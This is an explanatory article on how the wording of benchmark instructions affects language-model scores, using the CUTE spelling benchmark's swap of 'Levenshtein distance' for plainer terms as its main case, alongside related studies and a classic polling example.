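# Prompt wording and benchmark scores: testing alternative phrasings and reading their agreement

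## What is a wording check on a benchmark?

A benchmark is a standard test for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It consists of a list of questions or problems and a key listing the answers that count as correct. An evaluator sends each question to the model, marks the replies against the key and reports the percentage right. Companies quote these percentages when they launch a model, and governments have begun to write guidance on producing them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool.

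A benchmark score depends on the model, but it may also depend on how the evaluator phrased the instruction. A wording check tests for this. The evaluator rephrases the instruction, keeps everything else the same, runs the benchmark again and compares the results.

### What goes into a prompt

One possible question is "Which word is closer in spelling to 'happy': glad or apply?" "Glad" is close to "happy" in meaning, but the right answer is "apply", which is two single-letter edits away (drop the h, put in an l), while "glad" is five edits away.

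The prompt is the text an evaluator sends to the model, and it usually contains more than the question. A full test built on this question might look as follows.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Which word is closer in spelling to [word]: [option] or [option]? |
| Worked examples | The same question about "stone", "rock" and "store", with the answer "store" filled in |
| Item | happy, glad, apply (correct answer: apply) |
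| Answer format | Reply in the form "Answer: word" |
| Scoring rule | Correct if the word after "Answer:" is "apply" |

The instruction and the item share a sentence here, as they do in many benchmarks, but they can still be separated because the instruction stays the same across items while the three words change. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, in *State of What Art?*, call the constant part an instruction template, a string of text with gaps where the item goes. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls the instruction a "directive" and the worked examples "exemplars" or "shots".

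Worked examples are optional in a benchmark prompt. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes how the firm tests and ranks current models, specifies clear instructions and no examples, on the grounds that modern chat models can follow directions without them.

The scoring rule never appears in the prompt, but it has to fit the answer format. Under the rule in the table, a reply of "It's apply, since the two share four letters" earns no points. GPQA Diamond is a four-option test of hard science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks itself, gives no points on this test unless the reply has the form "Answer:" followed by a letter. One older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs, although random guessing would average 25%.

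That 25% is the chance level, the score expected from random answering. For the "happy" question it is 50%. On a test of a thousand such items, guessing scores between about 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, so a score of 52% is no evidence of skill. A chance-level score also does not show that the model is guessing. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports on small open models that scored close to the 33% chance level on a letter-counting test. The Gemma and Qwen models gave the same count, typically 1, for most words, while the LLaMA models spread their answers about evenly over the possible counts.

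### One wording per task

Benchmark makers nearly always write one instruction for each task and use it for every model. Mizrahi and colleagues found a single template per task in three of the best-known benchmarks (MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM). LMENTRY, a set of elementary language tasks, is an exception that uses three templates per task and averages over them. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the same single-prompt practice on public leaderboards.

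There are decent reasons to test models with a single wording. If every model gets the same words, differences in wording can't explain differences between their scores. Using one wording also saves money, because each extra wording means running the whole test again. Mizrahi and colleagues tried about 240 wordings per task on ten tasks and about 175 on fifteen others, which took roughly 6.5 million model answers even with only 100 items per task.

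Using the same prompt for every model makes scores easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model badly shows little about what that model could do with a better one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the US, the UK and Japan, advises in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators always score every model in the same way, but it is less strict about prompts. An evaluator who wants to know the upper limit of a model's ability may adjust the prompt for each model, and should record every adjustment.

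A score of "62% on spelling similarity" describes how a model did on that task when prompted with one particular sentence, though people who see a single score in a table rarely think about the wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, point out that people use scores to decide whether a model can do a task and which of two models is better, and that both uses assume one wording is representative of how the model responds.

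NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation, also from 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimating generalized accuracy involves more uncertainty because the test questions are only a sample. NIST applies this distinction to questions, but it also applies to wordings. A score can describe performance on one phrasing or estimate performance across all reasonable phrasings of the task. Readers generally want the estimate, but a one-wording benchmark samples only one of those phrasings.

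Readers of a benchmark score often cannot see which wording produced it. Epoch AI measured a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on GPQA Diamond, compared with the announced 65%. It attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings but could not trace it further, because benchmark administrators often leave out the prompt and other settings they used.

### Changing the words and nothing else

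A proper wording check changes the instruction and keeps the items, answer key, answer format, scoring rule and model settings the same. If the worked examples repeat the instruction, they need the new phrasing too, or the prompt will contain both versions. Wording sensitivity is how much scores change when the same task is phrased differently.

Scores are one thing to compare, and individual items are another. A flip is an item that the model answers correctly under one wording and wrongly under another. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 items right with each of two wordings. The scores match exactly. Yet the 600 correct items could be the same ones both times, or the two sets could overlap in as few as 200, in which case 800 items flipped. The score moves only by the difference between gains and losses:

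change in score = (items that went from wrong to right − items that went from right to wrong) ÷ number of items

For this reason, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) separate gains from losses in *The Wording Effect*, calling them "positive drift" and "negative drift".

Rewording the items is one of several experiments that look like wording checks but answer different questions. Thakur and colleagues did this with school maths problems, among others. One problem asks for the total thickness of four books on a shelf, which is 188 mm. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved the original version, and it still did when the researchers added an artist's studio or a polite request. When they split the problem into a string of smaller questions, the model replied that it lacked the information. Faghih and colleagues also reword the questions and keep the instructions fixed. This is the natural choice for maths problems,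 because each problem contains nearly the whole request and there is little separate instruction to rephrase. But the results apply only loosely to instructions. Each reworded item gets its own small change, and many of the effects will cancel out over a thousand items. A new instruction makes the same change to every item, so its effects can add up in one direction.

Layout changes are harder to keep out of a wording check, because paraphrasing tools and evaluators tend to change several things at once. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested models on 12 prompt templates that differ in the wording of the instruction, the answer labels (letters or numbers) and how they request the reply. This is a sensible way to cover the range of prompts people write, but an evaluator can't tell from it whether a drop in score between two templates came from the wording or the labels.

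Asking the model for more work is not a paraphrase either. Aali and colleagues found that average accuracy rose from 61.4% to 66.2% when the prompt also had the model reason step by step before answering. The task was the same, but the model now produced a page of reasoning, and the gain came from that reasoning.

A model's answer can change even when the prompt is repeated word for word. Language models normally choose each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely continuation, the International Network notes that outputs vary, for instance because of how the provider groups requests on its machines. When Faghih and colleagues sent the identical prompt twice at temperature zero, between 0.2% and 4.9% of answers changed from right to wrong or back, depending on the model and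 the test. With some randomness, the answers of one small model, Qwen-3 8B, differed on 6.6% of repeats on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The figure was 17.2% across reworded versions of the same question.

A wording check needs a repeat run of the original prompt as a baseline. If 5% of items flip after a rewording, an evaluator who has never run the same wording twice cannot tell whether the rewording caused any of the flips.

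### Testing a suspicion and measuring a spread

Evaluators run wording checks for two purposes that call for different designs.

Sometimes evaluators suspect a particular phrase. Suppose the example had read "Which word has the smaller Levenshtein distance to 'happy'?" Levenshtein distance is the count of edits used above: the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another. A model might fail this version because it cannot compare spellings or because it cannot interpret the term. If the term was the obstacle, replacing it with everyday words should raise the score. Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) made a swap of this kind in *CUTE*, a benchmark of spelling knowledge. Such a test needs perhaps two or three wordings, but they have to differ in the suspect phrase, and the evaluator should be able to say beforehand which result would confirm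 the suspicion.

At other times the evaluator doesn't suspect any particular phrase, but wants to know how much the score would vary across the many ways a person might word the task, of which the benchmark's wording is only one. This requires many paraphrases, and *State of What Art?* uses hundreds per task for this purpose. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) does the same on a smaller scale for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines and similar uses. It ran 6 models on 11 tasks with about 40 prompts per task, and found that the benchmark's default prompt could make a model score higher or lower than it typically does. A single language model wrote all the prompts, so they may be more alike than prompts written by forty people would be.

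The results to report from such a collection depend on who will use them. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that a company developing a model should care how steady its performance is across wordings. A company building a product on a model will pick one good instruction and keep it, so it can reasonably compare models by each one's score on its best wording.

An evaluator can easily run a check for one of these purposes and draw a conclusion about the other. Two or three synonyms chosen by hand because they seemed equivalent are a poor sample of all the ways to set a task, and close scores among them don't show that the spread across all wordings is small. If an evaluator suspects that the term "Levenshtein distance" in the original instruction affects scores, even forty automatic paraphrases may not test this, because most or all of them may keep the term.

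### Why spelling is hard for a language model

Spelling questions add a complication unrelated to phrasing, because language models do not receive text letter by letter. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into chunks called tokens, and the model processes each token as one unit. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, but it warns that the same word can split differently depending on its capitals and the text around it. Tokenizers also differ between companies. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude's tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's each split it into five.

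A common word is often a single token. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that a model that processes "apple" as one unit has no direct representation of its letters. The model can learn the spelling only indirectly, from training text that spells the word out. It easily learns the contexts a word appears in, and "happy" and "glad" appear in much the same sentences.

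Recent models still have this difficulty. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, counts 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 and which the tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared". The study also compared English words with random strings of characters, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces. Scores were similar in most cases, and where they differed significantly, the random strings were usually easier.

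A model that answers "glad" to the example question may therefore have misunderstood the instruction and compared meanings, or it may have understood the instruction but been unable to compare the letters. Better wording can help only in the first case.

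## What did the CUTE benchmark test by swapping its technical term?

The question about "happy", "glad" and "apply" comes from CUTE (Character-level Understanding of Tokens Evaluation), which Edman and colleagues published in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They worded it "Closer in Levenshtein distance to 'happy': glad or apply?", and most of the models they tested did no better than chance on such questions. To see whether the term "Levenshtein distance" was the obstacle, they asked the question again in plainer words.

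The wording check was a small part of a project by Edman and colleagues, who wanted to know how well a model can learn which letters its tokens contain when it never receives the letters themselves. Older tests didn't settle this. Correcting a misspelling also requires understanding the sentence, and a model can memorise inflections such as "walk" and "walked" from its training text. LMENTRY, a set of elementary language tasks, includes questions about a word's first or last letter, but a model could learn first letters from alliteration and acronyms. Most CUTE tasks require knowing every letter of the word.

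### Letter tasks and their word-level twins

CUTE has fourteen tasks, two of which are about similarity. The table shows the other twelve with the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The original study gives each model's scores only in a bar chart without numbers, so the figures here come from a rerun in *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025), a follow-up that extends the benchmark to eight languages.

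| Task | Question about letters | Score (%) | Question about words | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Spell out "there" | 99.8 | none | |
| Inverse spelling | Write the word spelled "t h e r e" | 98.4 | none | |
| Containment | Is there a "c" in "there"? | 67.1 | Is there a "the" in "the sky is blue"? | 86.8 |
| Insertion | Add "b" after every "e" in "there" | 4.2 | Add "is" after every "the" in the sentence | 62.0 |
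| Deletion | Delete every "e" in "there" | 56.6 | Delete every "the" in the sentence | 83.7 |
| Substitution | Replace every "e" with "a" in "there" | 34.4 | Replace every "the" with "is" in the sentence | 90.4 |
| Swapping | Swap "t" and "r" in "there" | 6.1 | Swap "the" and "is" in the sentence | 63.7 |

Chance level is 50% for containment, which has a yes-or-no answer, and practically zero for the rest.

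Five of these tasks have two versions with almost the same instruction, one applied to the letters of a word and the other to the words of a sentence. The word version helps show whether a model fails because it misunderstands the instruction or because it has trouble with letters. If a model can add "is" after every "the", it understands "add X after every Y", so its failure to add "b" after every "e" must come from the letters. Llama 3.1 8B inserts words correctly 62% of the time and letters 4% of the time. Some of its failures could still come from misunderstanding the instruction, but that can't account for a gap that size.

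CUTE deliberately uses easy words and sentences. For the letter tasks, Edman and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent English words of three letters or more, because a tokenizer is likely to keep a common word whole. The sentences have three to ten words and come from TinyStories, a collection of stories written by a language model in a style suited to three- and four-year-olds. Some models' tokenizers still split some words into several tokens, but removing those items changed accuracy by less than 1% on average.

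The CUTE paper also reran the letter tasks on random strings of consonants such as "fxqg", which averaged 1.6 characters per token, compared with 5.4 for the real words. The models did as well or better on the random strings in every letter task except inverse spelling, where some filled in vowels and turned "c q n r w" into "conquer". The instructions were no easier to understand in this run, but the models now received the letters almost one at a time.

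### The prompt and the models

Edman and colleagues tested thirteen models, all free to use, with 7 billion to 132 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Five were from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, four from Cohere's Command-R and Aya families, two from Mistral, and one each from Google (Gemma) and Databricks (DBRX).

Each prompt contained an instruction, four worked examples and then the real question. The spelling examples used the words "alphabet", "hello", "zebra" and "tongue". The prompt ended with "Answer:" and an opening quotation mark, so the model had to give its answer immediately, without first writing out the letters of each word and comparing them. The team used greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature zero.

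To score a reply, Edman and colleagues took the text up to the closing quotation mark. If a model opened with a pleasantry such as "Sure I can do that for you" and then repeated "Answer:", they discarded everything before the repeat. Scoring was otherwise strict. A model that spelled "hello" as "H-E-L-L-O" got no credit because the examples used spaces, even though a human marker would have accepted it. They chose this approach to avoid favouring any model unfairly, and they acknowledge that some scores may be too low.

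### Building a similarity item

Each similarity item consists of a target word and two candidates, one close to the target in spelling and the other close in meaning. The same three words serve for two questions:

- Closer in Levenshtein distance to "happy": glad or apply? (apply)
- More semantically related to "happy": glad or apply? (glad)

To find such triples automatically, the team scored how close words were in spelling and in meaning. For spelling they used a normalised Levenshtein score, which counts the edits needed to turn one word into another and adjusts for word length. They call it a distance, but their thresholds make sense only if a higher value means more similar spelling. For meaning they used fastText, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The cosine of the angle between two such lists is close to 1 for words that appear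 in similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated words.

The candidates had to pass a threshold on both measures.

| Candidate | Spelling score against the target | Meaning score against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Close in spelling ("apply") | 0.7 or more | 0.2 or less |
| Close in meaning ("glad") | 0.3 or less | 0.5 or more |

Edman and colleagues set these values by trial, aiming for gaps wide enough that a person could sort the triples without knowing how to measure either kind of similarity. For example, it is easy to see that "apply" looks more like "happy" than "glad" does.

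CUTE doesn't give the formula for its normalised score, and there are several. The simplest subtracts from 1 the number of edits divided by the length of the longer word. "Happy" and "apply" are two edits apart and five letters long, which gives 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, too low to pass. Another common version allows only insertions and deletions and divides by the combined length of the two words, which gives 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Either CUTE used something like the second version or the printed example is an illustration and not a real item. The answer is "apply" in both cases, but anyone rebuilding the test would get a different set of items depending on the formula.

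This design makes scores on the spelling question harder to interpret, because the wrong answer is always the word with the related meaning. A model that compares meanings regardless of the instruction would score close to 0%, not 50%.

### The 2024 results

On the meaning question, every model except Aya-8B chose correctly 76% to 93% of the time, and larger models generally did better. On the spelling question, ten of the thirteen models scored near or below chance. The exceptions were Command-R+ and the two Llama 3 models.

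Size doesn't explain which models succeeded. DBRX, the largest at 132 billion parameters, did no better than chance, while Llama 3 8B, among the smallest, did well. Edman and colleagues suggest that the amount of training text may matter, but they couldn't test this because the makers of DBRX and Command-R+ hadn't disclosed how much they used. Their follow-up, *EXECUTE*, makes this explanation less plausible, at least for the other tasks. Among its models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Gemma 2 was trained on the least text (8 trillion tokens) and had the best average score, while Qwen 2.5 was trained on the most (18 trillion) and had the worst.

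Almost all thirteen models could spell words out very well, but most of them still couldn't say which of two words shared more letters with a third. Edman and colleagues concluded that the models mostly fail to understand orthographic similarity, meaning similarity in spelling.

### Swapping the term

That conclusion is weaker for the similarity questions than for the other tasks. In the other paired tasks, the instruction stays the same, so a model's success with words shows that it understood the instruction for letters. In the similarity questions, the instruction changes: one version uses "closer in Levenshtein distance" and the other "more semantically related". A model that answers the meaning question correctly may never have come across the term "Levenshtein distance".

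In an appendix, Edman and colleagues note that one could argue models don't understand the concept of Levenshtein distance, in which case the two similarity scores aren't comparable. They therefore also tried the prompt with "closer in edit distance" and with "closer in spelling". The first is still jargon, though more common, and the second is ordinary English. The three phrases may not ask for exactly the same thing, but the correct answer to the example is "apply" under each of them.

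CUTE reports that "the results were very similar" and keeps "Levenshtein distance" because it is "more well-defined". This is reasonable, since "closer in spelling" could refer to shared letters, shared beginnings or letters in the same order, and a benchmark needs an answer key that people can't dispute. "Edit distance" is more precise but still covers several measures that count different operations.

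They checked the other question the same way, replacing "more semantically related" with "closer in meaning", and again got similar results. Here they kept the more technical phrase because of antonyms. FastText scores words by the contexts they appear in, and opposites appear in much the same contexts, so the automatic selection sometimes paired a word with its opposite, such as "good" with "bad". If an item asked whether "bad" or "food" is closer in meaning to "good", the answer key would list "bad", and many people would object. "Bad" is clearly the more related of the two, so asking which word is "more semantically related" avoids that objection.

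In both cases the team chose the wording based on its definition, after finding that scores didn't favor either option. In a third comparison, the team chose by score. For a Russian version of the benchmark, they tried the instructions in Russian and in English, with Russian worked examples. The models generally did better with the English instructions, so Edman and colleagues reported only those results. They give no figures for the Russian instructions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

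### What "very similar" leaves out

The two-sentence account of the spelling check answers an obvious objection but leaves out nearly everything another evaluator would need to judge the result.

CUTE does not report the scores from this check, so "very similar" might mean that the three wordings came within one percentage point of each other or within six. It also does not list the models tested, which may have been all thirteen or only two or three. The choice of models matters because three matching scores from a model that is guessing are much weaker evidence than three matching scores from Llama 3.

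Edman and colleagues report 1,000 items for most of the tasks but give no count for similarity, where the number of triples depends on the thresholds. Without that count, readers can't tell how much scores should vary by chance. The range for guessing is 47% to 53% on 1,000 items but roughly 40% to 60% on 100, so with 100 items two wordings could differ by ten points even if the phrase had no effect.

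It is also unclear whether the team changed the phrase in the four worked examples as well as in the question. They don't report how many individual items changed result between wordings.

Finally, Edman and colleagues set no limit beforehand on how large a difference would still count as similar. Their follow-up, which does report the numbers, suggests they use the phrase "very similar" loosely. There they ran Llama 3.1 8B on both CUTE and the new version, *EXECUTE*, to see whether their changes to the data had altered the benchmark, and they again describe the results that way. The English averages were close, at 62.8% on CUTE and 61.9% on *EXECUTE*, but scores on individual tasks differed a good deal more.

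| Task | CUTE (%) | *EXECUTE* (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, average of 12 tasks | 62.8 | 61.9 | 0.9 |
| English, word insertion | 62.0 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| English, word containment | 86.8 | 97.3 | 10.5 |
| English, letter insertion | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Russian, average of 12 tasks | 53.9 | 51.0 | 2.9 |
| Russian, inverse spelling | 74.1 | 37.9 | 36.2 |

The paper notes the gap in word insertion, calling the task slightly easier in CUTE. This comparison changed the words, sentences and worked examples but not the phrasing of the instruction, so it can't show how large a wording effect is. But it does show that the paper called two sets of results very similar when scores on some tasks were more than ten points apart. The check on "Levenshtein distance" covered a single task, so there was no average over twelve tasks to even out such differences. The three scores may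 well have been within a point or two of each other, but the published text doesn't establish that.

### Scores below chance

Strict scoring can push a guessing model's score below 50%. If the model strays from the expected form in one reply out of five, its expected score drops to 40%. This could explain some of the below-chance scores on the spelling question, even if the model had no preference for the wrong word.

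The meaning question, whose replies have the same form, gives a rough limit on how many answers were marked wrong because of formatting. Every model except Aya-8B got at least 76% right, so formatting can account for at most 24% of its replies. If a model made formatting errors no more often on the spelling question, guessing would give it at least 38%. A score well below that would need another cause, most obviously that the model chose the word related in meaning. The chart's bars have no figures, so readers can't easily sort the models this way. Edman and colleagues released the models' outputs with the benchmark, so anyone could count the badly formed replies directly.

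### EXECUTE drops the similarity tasks

The 2025 follow-up covers Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian. It leaves out both similarity tasks because they need a fastText-like measure of meaning in each language and fluent speakers to choose the thresholds, which vary by language and have no clear criteria. The omission was unrelated to the term "Levenshtein distance". Similarity items had already caused problems in the Russian version of CUTE, where the team had to lower the threshold for similar spelling from 0.7 to 0.55 to keep enough items. They concede that some of the resulting triples were unclear. In one, the model had to choose whether the Russian word for "community" or the one for "joint" is closer in meaning to the word for "common".

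*EXECUTE* doesn't revisit the wording check, because with the tasks gone there was no reason to. It keeps every instruction in English, whatever the language of the items, partly so that models understand the task in the same way throughout.

For the remaining tasks, the paper also uses another method to check whether models understand the instructions. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, scores 13.5% on inserting letters into English words and 12.7% on swapping them. The team then rewrote the English items in Amharic characters, using a fixed cipher with one character for each Latin letter. Tokenizers rarely have whole-word tokens for Amharic script, so they break it into very small pieces. On the enciphered items, the same model scored 98.6% and 98.3%. It evidently understood the instructions to insert and swap, and could follow them once the letters were no longer hidden inside word-sized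 tokens. The same kind of cipher would have been informative for the similarity question too, but that question was no longer in the benchmark by then.

### Later scores on CUTE

Edman and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models built to read single characters might do better, but they couldn't test the idea because no such model had been trained to follow instructions. Several now exist, and most read bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes up one byte, so a byte-level model receives "happy" as five separate symbols.

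In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted the token-based model Olmo 3 7B into a byte-level model, Bolmo 7B. Olmo 3 7B scored 56.9% on CUTE and Bolmo 7B scored 78.6%. The training mix for the conversion included about 75 million tokens of CUTE-style exercises, such as spelling, reversing and swapping, on words that don't appear in the test. Olmo 3 7B reached 72.9% when the team gave it the same extra training without converting it. About 16 of the 22 points thus came from further training on this mix, and about 6 from the switch to bytes.

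Three earlier byte-level models, EvaByte, TFree-Hat and BLT, scored between 50.8% and 54.2%, slightly below the token-based Olmo 3. Access to individual letters therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use them. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 made up for its disadvantage by training on much more text.

The most recent results are the highest. In *Byte Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues compared byte-level and token-based models they had trained at five sizes. At 3 billion parameters, the byte-level model averaged 99.9% on 19 variants of the CUTE tasks, and the token-based model averaged 80.8%. Even the smallest byte-level model, with 200 million parameters, scored 99.2%.

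| Letter task | Token-based, real words (%) | Token-based, random strings (%) | Byte-level, real words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 81.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Deletion | 41.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Substitution | 32.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| Insertion | 31.5 | 95.1 | 99.8 |
| Swapping | 18.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |

The random-string tests use the same instruction and worked examples as the real-word tests. The token-based model followed "swap" correctly on 89.5% of random strings and 18% of real words, so rewording the instruction is unlikely to close that gap.

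These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones. Wang and colleagues first gave all their models extra training that included CUTE-style exercises. They rescaled the containment scores so that guessing counts as 0% instead of 50%, which lowers any score below 100%. They also added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to respond only with the final answer.

Neither study shows whether newer models can judge similarity in spelling. The 19 variants leave out both similarity tasks, and Minixhofer and colleagues report a single overall figure for CUTE. The finding that most models were at chance on "closer in Levenshtein distance" therefore comes from models from 2024 and earlier, which their makers have since replaced several times. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they could spell the three words letter by letter and count the edits, which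 the 2024 prompt left no space to do.

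## When do two wordings ask for the same thing?

A wording check only works if the new wording sets the same task as the old one. Otherwise, a change in the score may just mean that the evaluator asked a different question. The table lists four meanings of "the same task", roughly from least to most demanding.

| Standard | Two wordings meet it if | A pair that meets it but fails the next one |
|---|---|---|
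| Same answer key | every item in the test has the same correct answer under both | "closer in spelling" and "closer in Levenshtein distance", asked about "happy", "glad" and "apply" |
| Same truth conditions | the correct answers would match on any possible item | "forbid" and "not allow", in an opinion poll |
| Same reading by people | people understand them alike and answer them alike | "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" |
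| Same difficulty | they take the same knowledge and effort to follow | – |

Truth conditions are the circumstances in which a statement is true. "The glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty" have the same truth conditions, though a speaker would choose them on different occasions.

### Closer in spelling

The word "apply" is closer to "happy" than "glad" is under four ways of comparing their spelling. Levenshtein distance is 2 edits for "apply" and 5 for "glad", and Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which also counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as a single edit, gives the same result. Allowing only insertions and deletions gives 2 and 7. "Apply" also shares four letters with "happy", while "glad" shares one.

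With "cat" as the target, the measures disagree.

| Distance from "cat" | act | cup | cattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Damerau–Levenshtein | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Insertions and deletions only | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Levenshtein, divided by the length of the longer word | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If the options are "act" and "cup", the Levenshtein question has no correct answer, because both words are two edits away from "cat". "Act" is closer on the next two measures. Most people would probably choose it too, since it has the same three letters as "cat", but a person who goes by first letters would choose "cup".

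The choice between "cup" and "cattle" is worse, because the correct answer flips. By Levenshtein distance, "cup" is closer, at 2 edits to 3. Counting only insertions and deletions makes "cattle" closer, and so does dividing by word length. Someone asked which is closer "in spelling" would probably say "cattle", which contains the whole of "cat". A model that gave that answer to both questions would be right under "spelling" and wrong under "Levenshtein distance". On a test full of such items, even a model that understood every phrase would score differently from one wording to another if the evaluator used the same answer key for all of them. "Edit distance" is ambiguous here, since it may refer to any row of the table.

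CUTE's thresholds exclude items like this. If its spelling score is the simplest one (1 minus the last row of the table), then for a five-letter target the correct word is at most 2 edits away and the wrong word is at least 4. "Spelling", "edit distance" and "Levenshtein distance" agree on CUTE's items because of how Edman and colleagues selected them, and wouldn't agree on words drawn at random from a dictionary.

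### Related words and similar words

The phrases in CUTE's other swap, "more semantically related" and "closer in meaning", differ more. Words are related if they have to do with each other, and close in meaning if they stand for similar things. "Coffee" is related to "mug", but it is closer in meaning to "juice", which is also a drink. An item that asked about "coffee" and offered "mug" and "juice" would have a different correct answer under each phrase.

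Opposites cause the same problem. If the target were "good" and the options "bad" and "decent", "closer in meaning" would make "decent" correct, but "bad" would also be a reasonable answer under "more semantically related". CUTE's questions never include this choice, because the wrong option is always a word that only looks like the target.

An evaluator who rephrases a question normally keeps the old answer key. If the new wording has a different correct answer, a model that gives it is marked wrong. It's easy to change a question's meaning by accident. The CUTE paper, for example, uses "semantically similar" and "semantically related" interchangeably when it describes the task.

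### Synonyms that remove the thing being tested

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared two ways of rewording whole benchmark items, not just instructions, on 23 models with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. For the synonym version, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms, with instructions to preserve the meaning and keep specialist terms. For the syntactic version, a parser identified the subject, object and clauses of each sentence, and the same Llama model rearranged them, for example from active to passive.

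They did this on three benchmarks. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions on many subjects. In SQuAD, models have to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA consists of open questions about medical cases, and a language model marks the answers against 1,337 criteria.

| Benchmark | Unit | Average drop, synonyms | Average drop, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | percentage points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
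| SQuAD | F1, the overlap with the correct answer, out of 100 | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU scores by a statistically significant amount for 22 of the 23 models. The exception was the smallest model, which had scored 13.3% before the change, well below the 25% chance level. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

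Their own example suggests another explanation for part of the drop. The question is which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's view that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities" in the synonym version. The rewriting also changed the incorrect options, turning "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory of motivation, into "Anticipation-benefit".

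"Ladder of necessities" is a fair word-by-word synonym for "hierarchy of needs", but "hierarchy of needs" is a name, and the item tests whether the student has learned it. A student who knows Maslow's theory can still work out which option is meant, so this item is probably still solvable, though it now requires an extra translation step. Other items might not be. If the answer to an economics question were changed from "opportunity cost" to "chance expense", even an economist might miss it. The instruction to keep specialist terms clearly didn't always work, and Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the swaps, so the number of damaged items is unknown.

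Several of their results fit this explanation:

- SQuAD was the one benchmark where the rewriting prompt protected the text of the correct answer. Synonyms cost only 0.66 points more than syntax there, compared with 6.08 on MMLU. SQuAD also supplies the passage, though, so models don't need to recall any terms, and that could produce the same pattern.
- The ranking of the models on MMLU barely changed after the synonym swaps. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98. This is what one would expect if the items had become harder for everyone.
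- Larger models lost more points on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop). A model that knows more terms has more to lose when the terms disappear.

Kostić and colleagues read the correlation as evidence that size doesn't make models more robust. Much of the correlation may arise because a model scoring close to chance has few points to lose. Qwen3-235B lost 9.4 of its 60.5 points above chance, or 16%. Gemma 3 1B lost only 2.7 points, but that was 20% of its 13.8, so by this measure the smaller model was slightly more fragile.

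Some of the 7.72 points could still be real wording sensitivity. Giving both versions to people who know the subjects would test this. If their scores fell by a similar amount, the rewriting made the test harder. The 1.64-point drop from syntactic changes is easier to interpret because those changes kept the specialist terms.

### People and the word "forbid"

People also answer logically equivalent questions differently when the wording changes. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* recounts a classic polling example, reported by Donald Rugg in 1941. The poll asked one random half of a sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Not allowing something is the same as forbidding it, yet 75% of the first group would not allow the speeches, while only 54% of the second would forbid them.

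*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives the same result as 62% and 46%. These figures are consistent with the 75% and 54% in the other accounts if about one person in six had no opinion and those accounts left these people out, since 62 out of 83 is 75% and 46 out of 85 is 54%.

The effect has held up well. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1974 and twice in 1976. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of their book on survey questions, public opinion had become much more tolerant by then. Nearly 80% were against forbidding the speeches, but only about 55% were in favour of allowing them. Klein and colleagues included the question in a replication project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. The difference between the two wordings was statistically significant in 35 samples, and its effect size was about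 three times that in 1941.

The effect doesn't appear with every topic or every pair of phrases. Frankovic cites a 1989 US survey in which 34% would forbid a speech by an "admitted communist" and 35% would not allow it. Schuman and Presser found no difference between asking about "abortion" and "ending a pregnancy". A survey writer couldn't tell from the phrases alone that swapping "forbid" for "not allow" can change the answers while swapping "abortion" for "ending a pregnancy" doesn't.

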